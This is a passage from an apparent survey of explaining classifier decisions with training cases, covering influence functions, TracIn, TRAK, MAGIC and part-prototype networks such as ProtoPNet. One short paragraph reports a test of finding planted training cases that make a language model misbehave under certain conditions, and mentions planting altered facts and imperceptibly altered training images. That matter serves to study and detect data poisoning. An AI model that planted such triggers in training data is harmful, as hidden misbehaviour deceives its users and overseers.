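Showing a viewer the nearest training cases in latent space does not tell them what those cases have in common. The method in *CoProNN* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) replaces the training cases with images that illustrate a named feature. To explain a classifier of wild bees, an entomologist suggested features such as "fuzzy dark orange", and a text-to-image program generated pictures of each. The method passes these pictures and some random ones through the classifier's network and finds the ten closest to the input in its last layer. If at least four of the ten illustrate the same feature, the display names it, so the viewer does not have to guess which feature the pictures illustrate. However, an input's closeness to pictures of orange bees does not prove that the colour caused the decision, and the method can only find features that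 the entomologist thought of.

*Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners* (Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2022) explains the similarity score itself by showing other pairs with about the same score. A pretrained sentence encoder put "A man is playing a harp" and "A man is playing a keyboard" at a distance of 0.38. The method returned a pair about a guy playing hackysack and a man playing a keyboard, at 0.40, and another about "women" and "two women" running, at 0.19. This partly answers Hüllermeier's complaint that distances have no fixed scale. The method also looks for varied pairs. If a model treats two patients as similar, and the other pairs share the patients' illnesses but come from different social backgrounds, illness is the more likely reason for the similarity.

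### Cases from the other side of the boundary

Dodge (2022), in *Position*, argues against explaining decisions by similar cases. He points out that an explanation can draw on the input, the training data and the decision boundary, but similar cases leave out the boundary. The same distance between two cases can change the decision in one region and make no difference in another. He considers such explanations sound only for nearest-neighbour and similar classifiers. One program he helped build explained predictions of reoffending by reporting what had happened to people with identical features. For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of those people had the predicted label.

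That result is good evidence against comparing only input features, but Dodge's general verdict is too strong. The calculation with the final layer shows that closeness in latent space can guarantee the same decision even if the classifier never searches for neighbours. His complaint about the boundary still applies, because a display of similar cases does not normally include the distance to it.

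A contrasting case can help explain a classification. In the 1970s, Patrick Winston wrote a program that learned what an arch is partly from near misses, which failed to be arches in just one respect, such as having pillars that touched. A classifier's equivalent of a near miss is the nearest unlike neighbour, the case closest to the input that the model puts in a different class. Poché and Hervier treat it as a natural counterfactual, a real case that shows how the input could have differed to change the output. They pair it with the semi-factual, a case as far from the input as possible that still gets the same output.

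For the model that outputs Y when the first number is above 6, B at (7, 5) is the nearest unlike neighbour of the input at (5, 5), so the output changes somewhere between 5 and 7 on the first number. A semi-factual at (5.8, 5) would narrow this to between 5.8 and 7. In the robin example, the best contrast would be an unmarked robin that the classifier rejects, because it would show that a red breast is not enough for the classifier to accept an image and might lead the viewer to notice the watermark.

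A pair of cases can still mislead. Lisa Cummins and Derek Bridge, whose program KLEOR showed semi-factuals with nearest unlike neighbours, cautioned that a line between the two may cross the boundary several times. A model that output Y between 6 and 6.3, X between 6.3 and 6.6, and Y above 6.6 would give the same outputs for 5.8 and 7 as the simple model. Keane and colleagues also reported that good natural counterfactuals are hard to find, because a dataset may have no case that is close to the input and differs from it in only a few features. Nearly all the robins in the training data had the watermark, so the unmarked robin that would help most might be missing.

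A program can generate the missing case instead, but the image may no longer look like a real member of any class. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) checks for this using prototypes of the target class, selected with MMD-critic. It measures how close counterfactuals made by people and by programs come to these prototypes, using a similarity measure that depends on the model.

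## Tracing a decision to influential training cases

A training case can be close to an input in latent space but have had little influence on the model. The network might have classified the input the same way without it. To claim that a training case caused a classification, one has to know how the model would have classified the input if it had been trained without that case.

The direct way to measure how much a training case influenced a decision is to remove the case, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Ranking 50,000 training cases this way means training 50,000 more models. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) estimated the results without retraining by adapting the influence function, a statistical tool for measuring how much a single data point affects a fitted model.

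### The effect of removing one case

Training minimises the loss, a number that measures how badly the model's outputs match the labels. Let L(zᵢ, θ) be the loss on training case zᵢ when the model has parameters θ. The average over n cases is R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ), and θ̂ stands for the parameters that make this average lowest. Koh and Liang give one case z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

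R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

The lowest point then moves from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ, and four steps give an estimate of Δ.

1. The gradient, written ∇, lists the slope of a function with respect to each parameter. Every slope is zero at a lowest point, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0 before the reweighting and ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0 after it.
2. The Hessian, H, is the table of second derivatives of R at θ̂. It records how quickly the slopes change as the parameters move, so ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) ≈ HΔ when Δ is small.
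3. Substituting this, and ignoring the product of the small quantities ε and Δ, gives HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
4. Each case starts with a weight of 1/n, so removing z means setting ε = −1/n. The parameters then move by about (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a new input gives the estimated change in that loss:

(1/n) ∇L(z_new, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

If this number is positive, removing the case would make the model worse on the new input, so the case was helpful. If it is negative, the case was harmful.

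Suppose someone fits a single number θ to the cases 1, 2 and 9, using the loss ½(θ − z)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, 4. For the case 9, the gradient is 4 − 9 = −5 and the Hessian is 1. With three cases, the influence estimate of how much θ would change if 9 were removed is therefore −5/3, or about −1.67. Removing 9 leaves 1 and 2, whose mean is 1.5, so the true change is −2.5.

The estimate is too small because it uses the Hessian for all three cases, although removing 9 also removes a third of the curvature. In general, removing z from n cases moves the mean by (θ̂ − z)/(n − 1), while the estimate is (θ̂ − z)/n. The true change is therefore n/(n − 1) times the estimate, or 1.5 times with three cases and 1.001 times with 1,000. The one-step Newton approximation, an older statistical formula, corrects for the removed curvature. Here it divides the estimate by 1 − 1/3 and gives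 exactly −2.5.

The same training case can improve the prediction for one input and worsen it for another. If the right answer for a new input is 8, removing the training case 9 raises the loss from 8 to 21.1. If the right answer is 0, removing it lowers the loss from 8 to 1.1. The estimated changes are +6.7 and −6.7, so both signs are right, but the first estimate is about half the true change.

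Influence functions are harder to apply to deep networks. The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang compute only its products with particular vectors instead of writing it out. The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, and neither is usually true of a deep network.

### Dividing up a score or a training run

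Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, divide the model's output among the training cases. Suppose the final layer computes a class score w·f from an input's latent vector f, and that training adds a penalty λ‖w‖² for large weights. Where all the slopes are zero, the slope of the penalty has to balance the slope of the loss. This makes w a weighted sum of the training cases' latent vectors, so the score of a new input is

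w·f = Σ αᵢ(fᵢ·f), with αᵢ = −(1/2λn) × (slope of case i's loss as its class score rises).

A training case with α = 0.5 and fᵢ·f = 6 adds 3 to the score, and one with α = −0.25 and fᵢ·f = 8 subtracts 2. With the usual classification loss, a training case that the model fits with near certainty has an α close to zero, however similar it is to the input.

Training cases that lower a class's score can help explain an error. In one example, a network labelled an antelope as a deer. Many of the training images that most lowered the "antelope" score showed an antelope with another animal and were labelled as the other animal. Machine-learning experts could see from these images what was wrong with the data.

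The formula does not predict what removing a case would do, because training without it would also change the other cases' weights. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that representer points are also limited because they depend only on the representation entering the final layer. If the original training did not include the penalty, developers have to refit that layer. The refitted model may differ from the original, although Yeh and colleagues found a correlation of almost 1 between the two models' outputs in a test with small photographs.

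TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, divides up the training run instead. When training uses case z, it changes the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ), where η is the step size. The loss on a new input then falls by about

η ∇L(z_new, θ)·∇L(z, θ).

TracIn adds up these products over every step that used z. In the example with the mean, suppose training starts at θ = 0 with η = 0.1, and the first step uses the case 9. The gradient is −9 for that case and −8 for a new input whose right answer is 8, so the estimated fall in the new input's loss is 0.1 × 72 = 7.2. The step moves θ to 0.9, and the loss actually falls by 6.8. If training uses 9 again when θ has reached 4, the estimate for that step is 0.1 × 20 = 2.

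In practice, developers save the parameters at a few checkpoints during training and add up the gradient products there, which avoids the Hessian. TracIn also deals better with near copies. If a dataset contains two almost identical cases, removing either may change nothing because the other remains, but TracIn credits both. However, it leaves out how one step changes the effect of later steps. Its exact form also requires training on one case at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic.

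Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn by giving wrong labels to 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They ranked the training cases by how much each one influenced its own loss. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions and representer points. This result is good evidence that TracIn finds errors in data, but the experiment does not test whether the scores predict the effect of removing a training case.

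### Predicting outputs from subsets of the data

In the method from *Datamodels* (2022), developers train many models on random subsets of the training data and record each model's output for one input. They then fit a score to each training case so that the sum of the scores for the cases in a subset predicts the output of a model trained on that subset.

The cases 1, 2 and 9 form three pairs, with means of 1.5, 5 and 5.5. If the cases have scores of 0.5, 1 and 4.5, the scores in each pair add up to that pair's mean. Because these scores were fitted to subsets of two cases, they don't give the right mean for the full set. They add up to 6, but the mean is 4.

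For CIFAR-10 networks, *Datamodels* reports an almost perfect match between predicted and actual outputs on training subsets not used to fit the scores. Each "actual" output was an average over 100 networks trained on the same subset, so the result describes the training procedure more than any single network. According to *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), accurate scores may require training tens or even hundreds of thousands of models.

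TRAK needs only a handful of trained models. It treats a network as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values and uses each case's gradient as its list of features. It shortens these long lists by random projection, which roughly preserves their dot products, then applies the one-step Newton approximation to the shortened lists. Park and colleagues compared predicted outputs with those of models retrained on random subsets of the training data. TRAK did as well as datamodels on two standard tasks and ran 100 to 1,000 times faster. Influence functions and similarity in latent space did not give meaningful predictions in these tests, even though the similar cases often looked convincing. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) traces most of TRAK's error to the linear approximation and the projection. The linear approximation still separates highly influential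 cases from uninfluential ones, but projecting onto too few dimensions can make TRAK miss the influential cases.

### How well influence functions predict retraining

Koh and Liang found that the estimated and actual effects matched closely for logistic regression, a simple model that satisfies the method's assumptions. They also tested a network with 2,616 parameters that classified handwritten digits. For the network's 100 most influential training cases, the estimated and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

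Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that this success did not extend to many larger networks. They measured the rank correlation between estimated influences and those found by retraining, which is 1 if both put the cases in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For one difficult image of a digit, the correlation was 0.87 with the small network and 0.22 with ResNet-50, a much deeper one. In a tiny network that classified irises, the correlation was 0.97 with a penalty on large weights and 0.51 without it. Some deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 still reached correlations of about 0.7.

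For ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. But retraining was a poor standard there. Training the original model a little longer on all the data changed the loss on one test image by 0.68, and variation of that size could easily hide the effect of removing a single photograph. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined these tests in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* and considered the proposed reason for the fragility still unclear.

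Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that influence functions answer a different question accurately. They identify five reasons why the estimates differ from retraining. Two are computational errors, from the linear approximation and from approximating the inverse Hessian, and these were small in their experiments. The other three mattered more:

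- Retraining from a random start can end at quite different parameters, while influence functions describe changes near the existing ones.
- Developers usually add a "damping" term so that they can invert the Hessian, and this term holds the parameters close to their old values.
- Training often stops before the loss reaches its lowest point, so further training would change the model even if nobody removed a case.

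Bae and colleagues define a quantity that includes these restrictions, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes how the parameters would change if the model were trained to fit one case less well, with penalties for changing its predictions on the training data and for moving away from its current parameters. They removed randomly chosen digit images and compared the influence estimates with three standards. The table gives the rank correlations.

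| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from existing parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Some of these correlations with retraining are much lower than those Basu and colleagues found. One likely reason is that they mostly tested the cases with the highest estimated influence, and in their small network the estimates were much less accurate for cases lower in the ranking. A large influence score therefore deserves more trust than a small difference between two scores.

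The PBRF gives influence functions a clear meaning. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it to define influence in language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it as the standard for judging estimates for groups of cases. But for deep networks, the table gives little support for the idea that a decision would have been different, or at least less certain, without the case that influenced it, which is probably what someone would assume on hearing that the case was influential.

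### Methods since 2025

The best methods have become much more accurate since these tests. *MAGIC* (2025) computes a metagradient, the derivative of a model's output with respect to the weight of every training case, taken through the entire training run. Unlike TracIn, it includes the effect of each training step on all later steps. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), MAGIC predicts the effect of removing data almost perfectly.

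MAGIC's accuracy requires a pass forwards and backwards through training for every input that someone wants to explain. Developers need to be able to repeat the original run. They may also need to modify the training procedure, since *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that this was necessary before metagradients could predict a model's behaviour. A hospital that buys a finished classifier could not use the method without the developer's help.

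MAGIC also fixes all the randomness in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the cases, so its results apply to one particular model. That is usually what someone asking about a single decision wants. Datamodels describe the average over many training runs, and a case that matters on average may have had little effect in the run that produced the classifier in use.

Much of the recent research concerns language models, where it is less obvious which output to explain. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) includes a test with a language model that answered multiple-choice science questions, a task close to classification. The test was to find planted training cases that made the model misbehave under certain conditions. A method that compared gradients had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.10 when it used the loss on the model's whole response and 0.30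 when it used the margin between answers, compared with about 0.11 for random guessing. Someone explaining a classifier faces a similar choice, because "Why did it output *robin*?" and "Why *robin* and not *sparrow*?" can lead to different training cases.

Other tests of influence in language models use planted facts. *DATE-LM* (2025) trained models on text with altered facts, such as "Canada" in place of "Italy". Models retrained without the ten highest-ranked cases for each altered fact repeated the false versions less often. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses invented facts, so the researchers know which documents a model could have learned them from. It warns that agreement with leave-one-out retraining does not guarantee better retrieval, because retraining is noisy.

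### Why influential cases can look irrelevant

The influence formula multiplies two gradients, and a training case that the model fits badly tends to have a large gradient. Outliers and mislabelled cases can therefore rank as the most influential for many inputs. In the example with the mean, 9 has a gradient of −5, while 1 and 2 have gradients of 3 and 2, so 9 is the most influential case for every input.

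In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured how often this happens. For 10,000 test photographs from CIFAR-10, the five most helpful cases for each photograph came from a set of only 4,869 training images. The network gave the correct class of these images an average probability of just 51%. In another experiment, a network identified "Vasyukov" as a Russian surname. The most influential cases included Tokovoi and Nasikan, Russian surnames that the network misclassified as Japanese, so their relevance to Vasyukov might be unclear to a user.

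Influential cases can also come from another class. Koh and Liang trained the final layer of an image network to tell dogs from fish, and some of the training images that most helped it recognise one fish were photographs of dogs. A photograph of a dog can help if it improves the network's boundary between the two classes. In a simpler classifier that compared pixels, fish close to the test image were mostly helpful and dogs mostly harmful, so influence matched similarity much more closely.

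Even the feature that makes a training case influential can be invisible. In the same dog-and-fish task, Koh and Liang altered one of the 1,800 training images, too slightly for anyone to see, and retrained the final layer. They chose a separate alteration for each test image and changed the network's output for 57% of the 591 test images it had originally classified correctly.

Barshan and colleagues respond by dividing each case's influence on an input by the size of its effect on the whole model. Suppose that reweighting an outlier would move two parameters by (3, 4), reweighting an ordinary case would move them by (1, 0), and the loss on the input depends only on the first parameter. The outlier then has an influence of 3 and the ordinary case 1. Dividing by the lengths of the two movements, 5 and 1, gives relative influences of 0.6 and 1, so the ordinary case now ranks first.

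For the CIFAR-10 photographs, relative influence drew the five most helpful cases from more than 26,000 training images, and the network gave the correct classes of those cases an average probability above 90%. For Vasyukov, it returned Gasyukov, Tsayukov and other names ending in "kov". Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine similarity of gradients, which also ignores the size of the gradients. It did best in their tests of whether a measure depends on the model and gives plausible explanations. But one of those tests was whether the retrieved case belonged to the right class, which would count against a photograph of a dog that did help the network recognise a fish.

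These measures select cases that look more relevant but have less causal effect. Barshan and colleagues removed the top-ranked training case for each of 100 digit images, retrained a logistic regression model and measured how much the loss on the image changed. The average change was 0.0106 for ordinary influence, about 0.0085 for relative influence and 0.0048 for the nearest neighbour. The difference between the first two is small compared with the uncertainty in each, so relative influence may have given up little causal effect here. Removing the nearest neighbour had less than half the effect of removing the most influential case.

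Dividing by the overall effect can also hide the cases that a developer most needs to see, such as a mislabelled image that distorts many outputs. The image is a good candidate for correction even though it illustrates any one of those outputs poorly. Barshan and colleagues suggest that a data scientist may want to see the lists of influential cases both with and without this division. They did not test whether users find the cases chosen by relative influence more helpful, and they say that this would need a large user study.

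### What influence explains about one decision

Even the most influential training case rarely determines a decision on its own. The average change of 0.0106 in the digit experiment would lower a probability of 90% to about 89%. Saying that the case slightly raised the model's confidence would therefore be more accurate than saying that it caused the decision.

A pattern can matter even when no single case has much influence. If 1,000 training robins carry the photographer's watermark, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, because the network still learns to rely on the watermark from the other 999. Only removing the whole group would reveal the effect. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) explain in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that the usual influence estimate is least reliable for such large changes. Their second-order correction improved the estimates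 for linear models.

Koh and Liang give an example of influence explaining an error well. They trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Before training, they removed 20 of the 24 young children from the data, so that three of the remaining four had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many other children. Inspecting its weights did not reveal the problem, because 14 other features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. But for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other case.

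A doctor who saw this result would have good reason to distrust the prediction, because it depended so heavily on four patients. She could also see what the four had in common, since the data had a named feature for being a child. Koh and Liang estimated how changes to the four children's records would affect the loss, which confirmed that this feature mattered.

She would learn much less from four influential photographs. She could check them for a wrong label or an unusual case, but she would still have to alter the input, as with the watermarked robins, to find out which feature the network used.

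## Networks that classify by comparing parts with prototypes

Part-prototype networks such as ProtoPNet show which patch of the input matched which patch of a training image. These matches narrow down which features the network used, whereas a similar or influential photograph alone does not show this. Most later designs change one or two of ProtoPNet's components.

### From a photograph to a class score

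Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet mainly on CUB-200-2011, a standard set of photographs of 200 bird species. The network classifies a photograph in four steps.

1. An encoder turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 positions holds a latent vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, which stands for one patch.
2. The network compares every prototype with all 49 vectors. A prototype is a vector of the same length, and each species has ten of them, which makes 2,000 in total.
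3. For each prototype, the network keeps only the similarity score of the best-matching patch, wherever it is in the picture.
4. A final layer multiplies the 2,000 scores by weights and adds them up to give each species a total.

The similarity score of a patch z and a prototype p is

log((d + 1) / (d + ε)), with d = ‖z − p‖²,

where d is the squared straight-line distance and ε is a small number that keeps the score finite when d is 0. With ε = 0.0001, the score is 9.21 for d = 0, 0.69 for d = 1 and 0.22 for d = 4. An exact match therefore counts for more than thirteen matches at d = 1.

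Suppose a network has two classes, robin and sparrow, with two prototypes each. In a new photograph, the best matches for the robin prototypes are at d = 0 and d = 1, and those for the sparrow prototypes are at d = 1 and d = 4. If each class's score weights its own prototypes by 1 and the others by 0, robin scores about 9.9 and sparrow about 0.9. A softmax converts these scores into a probability of 99.99% for robin.

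To explain the output, the program enlarges the grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the best match. It shows the training patch, the score and the weight beside the box. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker matched a prototypical head with a score of 6.499, and its wing matched a prototypical wing with a score of 4.392. A viewer can check the sum of the weighted scores. The box shows only roughly which pixels produced a score, because the encoder combines information from neighbouring areas and a patch's vector can depend on pixels outside the box.

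### Training the prototypes

Training has three stages, which developers can repeat. In the first, it adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together while the final layer stays fixed, with a weight of 1 between a class and its own prototypes and −0.5 between a class and all others. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus weighted versions of two further losses:

cluster = average over training images of the smallest d to a prototype of the image's own class,

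separation = −(average over training images of the smallest d to a prototype of another class).

If the smallest distance from any patch of a robin photograph to a robin prototype is d = 0.5, and the smallest distance to a prototype of another species is d = 3, the photograph contributes 0.5 to the first average and −3 to the second loss. Training lowers both by moving the photograph's patches closer to robin prototypes and further from the others.

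After the first stage, a prototype is a vector that may not correspond to any image. The second stage, called projection, replaces it with the latent vector of the closest patch in any training image of its class. The program can then show that patch as the prototype, because the patch's vector is the one it uses for comparisons.

The third stage refits only the final layer. A penalty pushes the weights between a class and other classes' prototypes from −0.5 towards 0, because Chen and colleagues want to avoid reasoning of the form "it is this species because it is not that one."

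### When projection leaves the output unchanged

Moving a prototype changes its scores, so projection could change the network's decisions. Chen and colleagues prove that it doesn't for some photographs that the network classified correctly beforehand. The proof requires a number δ between 0 and 1 that meets these conditions:

- Each prototype has the same closest patch in the photograph before and after projection.
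- Each prototype of the correct class starts within √(1 − δ) of its closest patch and moves by at most √(1 + δ) − 1 times its distance from it.
- Each prototype of another class moves by at most θ times its distance from its closest patch, minus √ε. Here θ is the smaller of √(1 + δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2 − δ).
- Every class has the same number of prototypes, m, and gives a weight of 1 to its own and 0 to all others.

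The correct class's score then falls by at most

Δ = m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)),

and no other class's score rises by more than Δ. If the two highest scores are at least 2Δ apart, the output stays the same.

With δ = 0.5 and ten prototypes per class, the theorem requires every prototype of the correct class to start within 0.71 of a patch and move by at most 22% of its distance from that patch. Prototypes of other classes may move by at most about 18% of their distance, less √ε. The two highest scores must also differ by at least 16.2, so the network must assign the top class about 11 million times the probability of the runner-up. The required gap is at least 13.9 for any δ, a ratio of about a million. Such gaps are possible, since ten exact matches would score 92, but the theorem does not cover close decisions. It also assumes weights of 0 between a class and other classes' prototypes, but these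 weights are still −0.5 during the first projection.

The theorem therefore gives developers reason to expect that small moves do little harm, but they still have to measure the effect. In ProtoTree, a later design, projection moved prototypes by only 0.002 on average, and accuracy stayed at 82.2%.

### Accuracy in 2019

The table gives the accuracies that Chen and colleagues published in 2019 for photographs cropped to the bird, beside those of ordinary networks with the same encoders.

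| Encoder | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

ProtoPNet did better with the two older encoders and up to 3.5 points worse with the other four. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised the accuracy to 84.8%, but checking the sum would mean examining 6,000 prototypes. On uncropped photographs, three combined ProtoPNets reached 80.8%, an ordinary network reached 84.1%, and the best network in the comparison, which highlights parts of the picture but shows no prototypes, reached 86.5%.

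### Trees, shared parts and sparse scores

Even 2,000 prototypes are too many to inspect. In *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) used about 200, arranged in a decision tree called ProtoTree. Each branching point tests for one part by measuring the distance between a prototype and the closest patch of the photograph. The "present" branch gets a weight of exp(−distance), and the "absent" branch gets 1 − exp(−distance). The weight of a whole path is the product of the weights along it.

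For example, a prototype tree can identify a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye. If the closest image patches are at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 3 from these three prototypes, the path's weight is 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.95, or about 0.70. Every path contributes to the output during training, but afterwards the tree can use just the heaviest one. This gave the same answer as the full calculation for 99.9% of test images, and it leaves the viewer at most nine comparisons to check.

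ProtoTree's accuracy was three percentage points higher than ProtoPNet's 79.2%, but the tree may not be the reason. ProtoTree also used a larger encoder, pretrained on photographs of plants and animals, while ProtoPNet's was pretrained on general photographs.

The tree also revealed a bias. It used a green leaf as a prototype to tell grey catbirds from black terns, because the terns in the training photographs usually had sky or water around them. Three whole photographs of catbirds might not have led anyone to notice the leaves. This is good evidence that showing parts can help a developer notice when a model uses the wrong feature, at least when that feature fills its own patch.

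Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, object to classifying images by absent parts. A tree could classify a bird as a sparrow because it lacks red feathers, a long beak and wide wings, which many other species also lack. Nauta and colleagues consider absence an advantage, since people also reason that way and it reduces the number of prototypes. Both have a point. The tree's decision may well be accurate, but an explanation made up of absences shows only pictures that the bird does not resemble.

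ProtoPool, by Rymarczyk and colleagues, reduces the number of prototypes by sharing them between species. Prothonotary and Wilson's warblers are both yellow, but ProtoPNet would need a separate yellow prototype for each. ProtoPool gives each species up to ten slots and fills them from a common pool of 202 prototypes. At first, every slot is a nearly even mixture of the whole pool. Training concentrates each slot on a single prototype, and an extra loss penalizes giving the same prototype to two slots of one species.

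ProtoPool also changes the similarity score, because a prototype of plain sky can match most of a picture. It subtracts the average score over all patches from the highest score. In one example, a prototype for striped wings had a highest score of 6.10 and an average of 0.52, so its final score was 5.58. A sky prototype that scored 6.10 on every patch would get 0.

With a ResNet-34 encoder, ProtoPool reached 80.3% accuracy, slightly more than the 79.5% that Rymarczyk and colleagues list for a ProtoPNet with 1,655 prototypes. Sharing prototypes therefore made the model much smaller with little or no loss of accuracy, although TesNet, which keeps 2,000 separate prototypes, did better than both, with 82.7%.

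#### PIP-Net

Having fewer prototypes does not help if one of them stands for several different things. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) designed *PIP-Net* to address this problem. Each number in the encoder's latent vectors serves as the score of one possible prototype (*Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, 2024), so the network has no separate layer of prototypes. At every position in the grid, a softmax function turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1, so one prototype's share of a patch can rise only if the combined share of the others falls. For example, raw values of 4, 1 and 0 become shares of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02.

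The network keeps each prototype's highest share anywhere in the picture, sₖ, and computes the score of class c as

Σ wₖ꜀ sₖ, with every weight wₖ꜀ at least 0.

A prototype can therefore add evidence for a class but never subtract it. Most of the weights linking prototypes to classes are 0, so the list of reasons for one class is short. A version that *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) tested on chest X-rays had 768 prototypes available. If no part of a picture matches a prototype with a nonzero weight, every class scores close to 0, so developers can have the program decline to answer.

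Developers first train the encoder without class labels to make each prototype stand for one thing. The encoder receives two altered views of the same picture and learns to assign corresponding patches to the same prototype. This rewards consistency, but a consistent prototype can still lack an obvious meaning to people. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on PIP-Net, reports that users often find conceptually unclear parts in PIP-Net's explanations.

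PIP-Net also omits projection. Its prototypes are units of the network, each illustrated by the training patches to which it responds most strongly. The comparison is still part of the classifier, but unlike ProtoPNet, PIP-Net doesn't compare the input with particular stored patches.

#### Parts that move, and vision transformers

A ProtoPNet prototype covers one position in the grid, so it can represent an arrangement such as a beak beside an eye stripe only if the encoder has already combined them. Jon Donnelly, Alina Barnett and Chaofan Chen introduced Deformable ProtoPNet in 2022. Each of its prototypes consists of several smaller parts that can shift relative to one another to fit the bird's pose, so the display can show several boxes for one prototype.

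Other developers replaced the convolutional encoder with a vision transformer. A transformer divides the picture into patches at the start, but at every layer each patch's vector takes in information from all the others, so its final vector may describe much of the picture. To address this, ProtoPFormer has separate prototypes for the whole bird and for its parts, and uses the whole-bird prototypes to keep the part prototypes on the bird. Another transformer version, by Chiyu Ma and colleagues (2024), builds each prototype from a varying number of small patches so that the prototype can follow an irregular shape.

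### Many prototypes on one wing

ProtoPNet's ten prototypes for a species may not show ten different parts. In *Diverse by Design*, Lin and Wright (2026) found a species for which six of the ten fell on nearly identical wing patterns. For the American goldfinch, five of the ten fell on the background. Zhu, Fan and colleagues, in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025), likewise describe existing prototypes as usually repetitive. A viewer who sees six matches may mistake one piece of evidence, counted six times, for six separate pieces.

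ProtoPNet's cluster loss and fixed weights help to explain the repetition. The cluster loss uses only the smallest distance, so a single well-placed prototype is enough to keep it low. Because the weights are fixed at 1, every other prototype can also raise the class's score by matching the same distinctive part. If the wing bar identifies a species best, ten wing-bar prototypes give that species a higher score than one wing-bar prototype and nine for weaker clues.

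Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, propose a more general cause, neural collapse. Late in training, a network tends to move the latent vectors of each class towards their average, which makes the classes easier to separate. If the patch vectors of a species all approach one point, so will its prototypes. Jia and colleagues overstate the case when they call this a "geometric inevitability". Researchers first studied neural collapse in the single last-layer vector that represents a whole image, not in the vectors of its patches, and ProtoPNet's prototypes for the goldfinch did not all end up in one place.

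#### Forcing prototypes apart

Jia and colleagues require the prototypes of a class to have length 1 and to be at right angles to each other. Training stays within the set of all such arrangements, called a Stiefel manifold, so two of them can't become identical. The similarity of a patch f to a prototype u is the squared dot product (u·f)². Each prototype also has a weight of zero or more, and training sets the weights of unneeded prototypes to exactly zero. Most bird photographs ended up with three active prototypes.

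Prototypes that point in different directions in latent space can still match the same part of the picture. With the prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1), a wing patch at (2, 2) has a similarity of 4 to both. If that patch is the best match for each, the display puts two boxes on one wing. Jia and colleagues therefore add one loss that makes each prototype respond in a small area and another that penalises overlap between these areas.

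In tests with a ResNet-50 encoder, the network reached 88.4% accuracy, compared with 84.0% for ProtoPNet and 85.1% for an ordinary network. Removing the right-angle requirement lowered accuracy to 85.2%, while removing the overlap loss lowered it only to 88.1%. The drop to 85.2% is good evidence that the right-angle requirement helps accuracy.

The effect on explanations is more mixed. The program shows the training patch most similar to each prototype but does not replace the prototype with it, which weakens the link between prototypes and real patches that projection provided in ProtoPNet. Squaring the dot product also makes (2, 0) and (−2, 0) equally similar to (1, 0), so patches with opposite vectors can match a prototype equally well.

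#### Measuring coverage and diversity

Lin and Wright's method, Diversity-Aware Prototype Learning (DAPL), uses ten attention heads, each producing its own version of the grid. Every species has one prototype per head, and the network compares that prototype only with its own head's grid. A further loss pushes the heads' prototypes apart. Training can also use masks of the bird's outline to penalise prototypes that respond mostly to the background.

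They measure the result with 15 labelled bird parts, such as the beak and the crown. Coverage combines precision, the share of prototypes that fall on a labelled part, with recall, the share of parts that some prototype reaches:

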